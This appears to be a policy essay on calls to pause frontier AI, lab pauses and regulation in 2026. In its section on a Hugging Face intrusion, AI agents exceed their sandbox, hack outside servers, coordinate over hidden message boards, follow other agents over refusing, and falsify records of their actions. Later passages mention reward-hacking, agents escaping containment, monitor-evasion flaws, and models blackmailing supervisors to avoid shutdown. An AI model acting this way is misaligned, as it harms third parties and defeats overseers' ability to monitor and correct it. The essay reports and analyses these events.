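On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders and joined by all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly. Other AI research could continue. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

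No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so his company may have met the letter's terms for a while without agreeing to them. Outsiders could not tell a pause from the ordinary gap of several months between large models.

Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point about laboratory research is fair, but governments can also use extra time to write laws and train inspectors before a dangerous model exists. Amodei himself now complains that "passing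 laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

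This is better evidence for the runaway-train claim than the failure of the 2023 letter, because Anthropic took back its own promise, while the companies had never agreed to the letter. The new condition removes the promise when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to hurry. In Anthropic's defence, a company that stops alone while equally capable rivals continue may lose its influence without making anybody safer. But if every company adopted the same condition, only the leader could be obliged to pause, and only when it was well ahead.

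### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release, so it tested them without many of the protections that surround its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had never intended to release.

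Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because the test's designers had made mistakes. Agents that were stuck discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

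OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 of them on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to other agents.

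The agents had worked out early how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

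Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Several recognised in their reasoning that this went beyond their task. One held back but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and said it had told the police, but it did not know whose agent it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. By then OpenAI's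 agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day and admitted its part on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the software store. Security staff repaired it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. The leaders handling the repair did not understand what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July a new message board was running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a series of missed warnings.

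OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. They had also learned to communicate without permission and to adopt each other's goals. But OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software made its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. It also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved that system with this incident in mind, though, so it may work less well on a different kind of incident.

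METR's investigation with the safety organisation Redwood Research was independent but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading. The agents often made mistakes. OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the period the researchers examined, a restriction that Fortune (2026) highlighted. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. METR also admitted that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by a worry that companies might not invite investigators in future.

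For anyone who relies on monitoring, the investigation's most troubling finding is that the agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models that July, and Meta reported a breach. In early August the UK's AISI said the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted on the internet without authorisation during a routine cyber test, and that some of their behaviour might have been deceptive.

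### Why this was loss of control

Misuse requires a person who means to cause harm, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. Delangue, whose company the agents attacked, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

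The case fits the looser definition of loss of control. The agents did what OpenAI had tried to prevent, and for eight days the company could not stop them because it did not know what was happening. The case does not meet the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, since OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto leaves open whether the year's incidents came from an uncontrollable technology or from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". They could have come from both. OpenAI was careless to run the test without its usual safeguards, but the agents found the flaws and organised the attack themselves.

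The usual defences against misuse, checking customers' identities and keeping the weights secret, would not have helped, because there was no customer and the model acted from inside the company. If somebody deliberately directed similar agents at Hugging Face, that would be misuse, and OpenAI expects comparable abilities to become widely available.

### Calls from inside the industry

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for a mechanism to slow development. Unlike most signers of the 2023 letter, they worked for the companies that would have to slow down. Their request was also more modest, since a company can support such a mechanism without stopping anything until one exists.

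Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic in early September. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, giving up a possible fortune shortly before the company went public. Alberto credits the resignation with bringing worries about safety into the mainstream.

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He did not want training to stop. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, in three steps:

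1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Evaluators could tell rivals whether a company was keeping a promise to pace its development, which the laboratories in a stag hunt would need to know, but the slowing itself would come from the second step. That step is legally awkward because competition law can restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so Amodei says parts of it would need government support.

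Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither he nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do very little to address worries about self-improvement, since a company can use a model for research without selling it.

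ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports at least the narrower claim that one company can wait. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes rules that would slow the race but doubts that Amodei should write them. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. Amodei partly confirms this in his essay, where he promises that coordinated pacing would let companies do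 safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Keeping that advantage also makes the plan easier for the leading companies to accept, and no plan can work without them.

### What the companies stopped

Since July, OpenAI has paused training twice and held back one model, while Anthropic has suspended some tests and delayed its next flagship. The table gives the companies' own accounts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, comes after pre-training.

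| Measure | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, safety tests and preparations for the next release |
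| Anthropic's suspended tests | Followed intrusions during its own cyber tests | Some tests that gave models internet access, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Other training and testing |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models, and attempts to break its own defences |
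| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | A public release planned for October | Still held back in late November | Releases of other models |
| Anthropic's delayed flagship | No incident, by Anthropic's account, but a wish for better safeguards | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |

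OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the August pause on the 18th, when some of the work had already resumed. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's later *Path to Astra*. Altman said that the pause would affect only later models, not the ones he expected to release soon, according to Liu's (刘, 2026) *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The pause also left OpenAI with new monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models.

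That September's pause was broader and shorter. It began after an incident on 20 September and ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quoted the company as saying that none had found an easy route that also hid their activity from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the models practise on stored copies of web pages instead.

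After the restart, it was still unclear whether the defences were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

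OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, and began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT six days later. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had decided to do either for its whole next generation. Anthropic pointed out that a model kept in-house still carries risks, as the Hugging Face attack had already shown.

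Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of these measures because no accident forced it. Amodei announced it on 30 November and said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to making them safer, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects would make up for some but not all of the lost time.

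### Whether outsiders can trust the pauses

Outsiders cannot tell a pause for safety from a failed training run. Liu reported that some people online suspected OpenAI of marketing, while others wondered whether laboratories would start to cite safety when a run had gone badly. They also asked what evidence the public would see that OpenAI had strengthened its defences.

The suspicion is hard to refute, but the timing gives some reason to believe OpenAI. Investors were already disappointed with its growth in August. Its revenue had risen from 5.7 billion dollars in the first quarter to 6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss had grown from 9.3 billion to 12.3 billion. A company in that position has little to gain from telling investors that its next products will be late. Anthropic has a stronger commercial reason to look careful, since it markets itself as the responsible developer.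 Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Evaluators inside a company could see whether the chips were idle and what its staff were doing instead. Mowshowitz calls the promise to let evaluators in excellent, but says the laboratories have not given them as much access as employees have because they want to protect trade secrets. As long as that is true, a rival considering a pause has to rely partly on a competitor's word.

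### Earlier cases of restraint

Scientists have paused promising work before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers widely observed the request, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on this approach for the researchers it funded.

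Amodei's pacing also aims to make safeguards keep up with the work. But the biologists of 1974 were mostly academics with public funding, and nobody had yet built an industry on their technique. A scientist who waited seven months might lose credit for a discovery, but not billions of dollars in sales. The government could also withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules. For containment, biologists could use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. An AI system, unlike bacteria, might search for weaknesses in the security around it.

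Human reproductive cloning shows that restraint can last much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, and dozens of countries have since banned making a baby the same way. Nearly 30 years later, nobody has verified the birth of a human clone, although the United States has no federal ban and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

But few people want a clone, couples who need help to have children have other options, and a cloned baby would give no company or army an advantage. A government that bans cloning gives up almost nothing. Frontier AI already brings its developers billions of dollars in revenue, and the US and Chinese governments both consider it essential to their power. However, training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, while a cloning clinic could operate in a few rooms, so frontier AI would be easier to police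 than cloning if governments wanted to.

Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to the AI race because the participants were rivals who stood to gain from continuing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, even though France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

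This is encouraging, up to a point, for people who want to slow AI. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide, so each government would soon learn if another had cheated. A data centre is also easy to see from a satellite, but satellite images don't show whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

### From weeks to years

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Gaining one year would take almost nine six-week delays like Anthropic's. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, the company would have to stop improving them for half of every year to return to its old average pace.

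Anthropic has also started to wait 14 days after training each record-breaking model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, but says that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, was nearly speechless at how little this was. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving towards a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but now thought 85 was more accurate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures assume that the company makes no progress during each wait, but the rule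 lets it keep working with older models.

An industry-wide pause would also need companies to stop at the same time, and so far they have not. OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in the month Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next flagship. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the laboratories agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. He would define the limit partly by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the models that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76.

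Pachocki published these trade secrets to get an agreement started, which is more than most supporters of pacing have offered. But other laboratories divide text differently and train on different data, so their scores may not be comparable, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted. The measure may also miss improvements made after pre-training. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested flexible limits on how far superintelligence should surpass humans. No other company has agreed to stop at a particular limit.

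The industry's leaders have mostly not wanted a longer pause, so the lack of one doesn't show that they tried and failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei would refuse even then, he objects to the pause itself, and his objection is little evidence about whether one could work.

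The pauses of 2026 show that a frontier company can stop. OpenAI stopped important work for two weeks and then for 11 days, and remained one of the leading developers. No one has yet shown that the whole industry can stop for longer. Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test than the first six weeks, because Anthropic has promised to wait longer if its safeguards are not ready, and its rivals have not promised to wait with it.

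## Policies proposed in response

Anthropic can decide to wait beyond January, but it can't make OpenAI wait too. A government can bind every company in its territory, which is the main argument for dealing with the race by law. Laws could also keep dangerous people away from powerful models, or require companies to detect misbehavior by their own AI systems. A measure that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another. For example, an identity check could keep dangerous people from using a model but wouldn't slow the race, and a limit on training wouldn't affect the models people already have.

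The term "superintelligence" has become confusing. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. His officials use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of any kind, while campaigners who want to ban superintelligence mean only AI that surpasses people.

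### Limiting who gets a dangerous model

In a staged release, a developer gives a small vetted group access to a new model, then admits others once it has learned more about the dangers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Under identity checks, individual customers must prove who they are before the company relaxes a filter. No federal law in the United States requires either measure. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported that American intelligence agencies screen the models.

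The main objection to staged release is that the delay it creates is short. An open model matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits less than five months after Anthropic restricted it. Small companies and hospitals are also unlikely to be among the vetted users. But if the makers of browsers and operating systems are included, they can repair flaws in the software that everybody else uses, and a few months is long enough for many repairs.

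In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the law also require strong security for model weights. Developers would regularly test their own defences by trying to break in, and would work with the government against the most capable attackers. The EU's AI Act already requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and California makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights. Critics can object that RAND expected protection against the most capable states to take years, and that security is pointless for weights a developer means to publish. Supporters can reply that most thieves are not major spy agencies, and that defences too weak to stop one may still stop a criminal gang or a resentful employee.

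### Chip export controls

Export controls are aimed at rival states and their companies, not at lone criminals. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions in this way (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

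A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre if the centre starts renting them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is about the power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

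Several American laws and bills apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. By a rough calculation, 750 chips that each managed 400 trillion useful operations a second would need more than ten years to do that much training. But the same chips could run more than 180 copies of GLM-5.3, which needs at least four of them. The rule could therefore slow the training of the next Chinese frontier model, but it would hardly hinder anybody who wants to run an existing one.

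The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that selling computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court could conclude that BIS needed that bill to issue the rule. BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of the old ones.

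A broader objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. But he thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right on both points, the controls are slowing China now and will matter less once it catches up.

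### The arithmetic of monitoring

Osmonbekov reported that Bill Gates wants the government to require AI developers to monitor their models and keep records that let the authorities see how people use them. The proposal is not law in the United States, but companies already do some of this voluntarily, which is how Anthropic found the cases of misuse it published.

Because malicious requests are rare, most of a filter's alarms will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a model 10 million requests about biology and that 10 of these are malicious. The filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It will flag nine or ten malicious requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 10,500 will be genuine. For half of the flags to be genuine, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent request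 in a million.

People then have to review the flagged requests. At five minutes each, 100,000 of them would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for five people. That is affordable if the 10 million requests arrive over a year. If they arrive in a week, the company needs more than 200 reviewers who know enough biology to judge them. Reviewers will also get bored, and in experiments that imitate airport luggage searches, people miss more weapons when weapons are rare. A reviewer might see 10,000 innocent requests before a malicious one.

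A second filter would help. If it were as good as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 and still flag nine of the ten malicious requests. But the two filters would probably make similar mistakes, because a vaccine researcher's question that triggers one is likely to trigger the other.

Gates's records could work better, since they let a company judge an account by everything its owner has asked. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 people who send 20 each, and reviewers look at an account only after five of its requests have set off the filter. If false alarms are random, the company should expect fewer than one innocent account to reach five. A single user who sent all ten malicious requests would almost certainly be caught. This is a strong argument for keeping records, but it fails if the attacker spreads the requests over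 ten accounts. False alarms are also not random, since a scientist who works on dangerous viruses asks about them every day and would soon reach five.

Judging accounts in this way reduces privacy, because a company has to keep everybody's history, including that of people it never flags. A law could limit the intrusion by leaving the records with the company, setting a date for their deletion and requiring a court order before the police read them. It could also require the first response to a flag to be mild, such as delaying an answer by an hour. That delay would do a scientist little harm, whereas a police visit based on one flag in 10,500 would be outrageous.

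Since monitoring misses anyone who runs an open model, it is most useful in the months before open models catch up.

### Kill switches

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, has called for "emergency brakes" or "kill switches" that would stop a rogue AI system. He also wants companies to be legally responsible for the harm such a system causes, according to Business Today. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants developers to build systems whose behaviour people can observe and always contain. A kill switch could cut a system's electricity, internet connection or permission to use other software. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

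Gates thinks kill switches are not enough. He believes AI can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off, so the urgent danger is people who use it to do harm. To stop them, he said, "you need insight and records of what's being done". A terrorist's conversation with a model looks like any other customer's, and nobody will shut down the whole service over a conversation they haven't noticed.

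The same problem arises with loss of control. OpenAI could have stopped its agents during the Hugging Face attack, but for eight days it didn't know it needed to.

Smith could reply, rightly, that a car needs brakes even though the driver must decide when to use them. A shutdown mechanism also costs less than most of the alternatives. It has to work without the AI's cooperation, since models in controlled simulations have tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown, as TVW mentioned. Somebody must also be willing to use it. A company whose model answers calls for hospitals and banks might hesitate to switch it off, because doing so would disrupt them all. Making the company liable for the harm, as Smith proposes, gives it a reason not to delay for long.

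### Incident reports and outside audits

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, argues that governments should not depend on companies to report their failures voluntarily. At a conference in India in October 2026, he called for mandatory reporting of possible loss of control and for independent auditors with real access to frontier systems, according to NDTV Profit (2026). He said he had left DeepMind because it signed a deal with the Pentagon that, in his view, broke its commitments.

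Some of the proposed policies are already law. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will give developers 72 hours to report. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so this clause would not cover the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a company could dispute at length. The law is therefore weakest on near misses, the incidents that would give a regulator time to act. Airlines routinely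 report near misses, and this has greatly improved aviation safety.

Companies object that reports can reveal trade secrets or show attackers where the weaknesses are. Reporting confidentially to a regulator mostly answers this objection. It is harder to keep auditors independent, because an auditor who depends on a company for access or fees has a reason to soften its criticism. METR acknowledged a similar concern after its investigation at OpenAI. An auditor would face less of this pressure if the government appointed it and the company couldn't refuse to let it in.

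### Permission to release and permission to train

Amodei's June proposal would give the government power to block dangerous models. He compares AI models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they have passed safety tests. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

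None of this is federal law, and Axios reported at the time that it went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. A president could use the power to punish a company he dislikes. Amodei wants to limit the power to his four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That would leave a president fewer excuses for misusing it, but somebody would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

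A power over releases would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Turner wants governments to step in earlier, by monitoring large concentrations of chips and licensing the biggest training runs. Small laboratories and businesses would not need a licence. No government has been able to see inside most training runs while they were under way, so this would be a much larger change than testing finished models.

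The threshold is difficult to set. If the computing power needed to reach a given standard keeps falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years by one that needs about 6 per cent as many. A licence requirement fixed at 10^26 would not apply to the equally capable model. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the requirement would then start to cover the small laboratories that Turner wants to leave alone. Testing what a finished model can do avoids this problem, but it happens only after training.

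### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. These conditions make more sense than the earlier letter's six-month pause if nobody knows how long the research will take.

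The statement has no legal force and doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition. An international body strong enough to stop every government and company might become the kind of concentrated power that Altman warned the Security Council about. Supporters can reply that inspectors already check nuclear material in many countries without governing any of them, and that training a frontier model takes a large data centre.

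Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 and wrote a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has set rules and started to review models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

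The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weakest part. The summary from Sanders and Casar counts AI as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Someone could argue that models already on sale meet this definition, in which case the agency would have to supervise the destruction of products that hundreds of millions of people use. Reports of the bill use a narrower definition, under which the AI must exceed human ability, and Congress would have to choose between the two.

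The pause could also be long. The Department of Homeland Security opened within a few months of its founding law, but it mostly combined existing agencies. This department would have to hire people who understand frontier AI and write its rules from scratch. Supporters, who include current employees of AI companies, would not see the delay as a defect. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called the most likely result of the present course "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

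The bill's chances improved slightly in November. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new majorities take control in January, when any bill the present Congress has not passed will have to be reintroduced. Trump opposes a pause and can veto one. Even if all their members wanted a ban, Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. Many Democratic members have never said they want one.

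### What is in force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Lets the European Commission demand information, order changes, remove a model from the EU market and fine its developer |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
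| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Adds a third state law on transparency |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary for companies | Lets developers share models with the government before release |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, not enforceable | Commits six companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
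| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Requires licences for large data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September 2026 | Provides for talks on risks and a channel for reporting incidents |

Europe has the strongest of these powers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If that is not enough, the Commission can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This is close to the blocking power that Amodei wants for the United States. But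 a company could obey such an order and still sell the model elsewhere. It is also doubtful how far the Act applies to a model that a laboratory in California uses only for its own research.

The White House accord is the weakest of these policies. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it morally binding, but nobody can take a company to court for breaking it. Its best feature is the outside auditor, who could tell the public that a company had broken the accord if the company allowed the auditor to publish.

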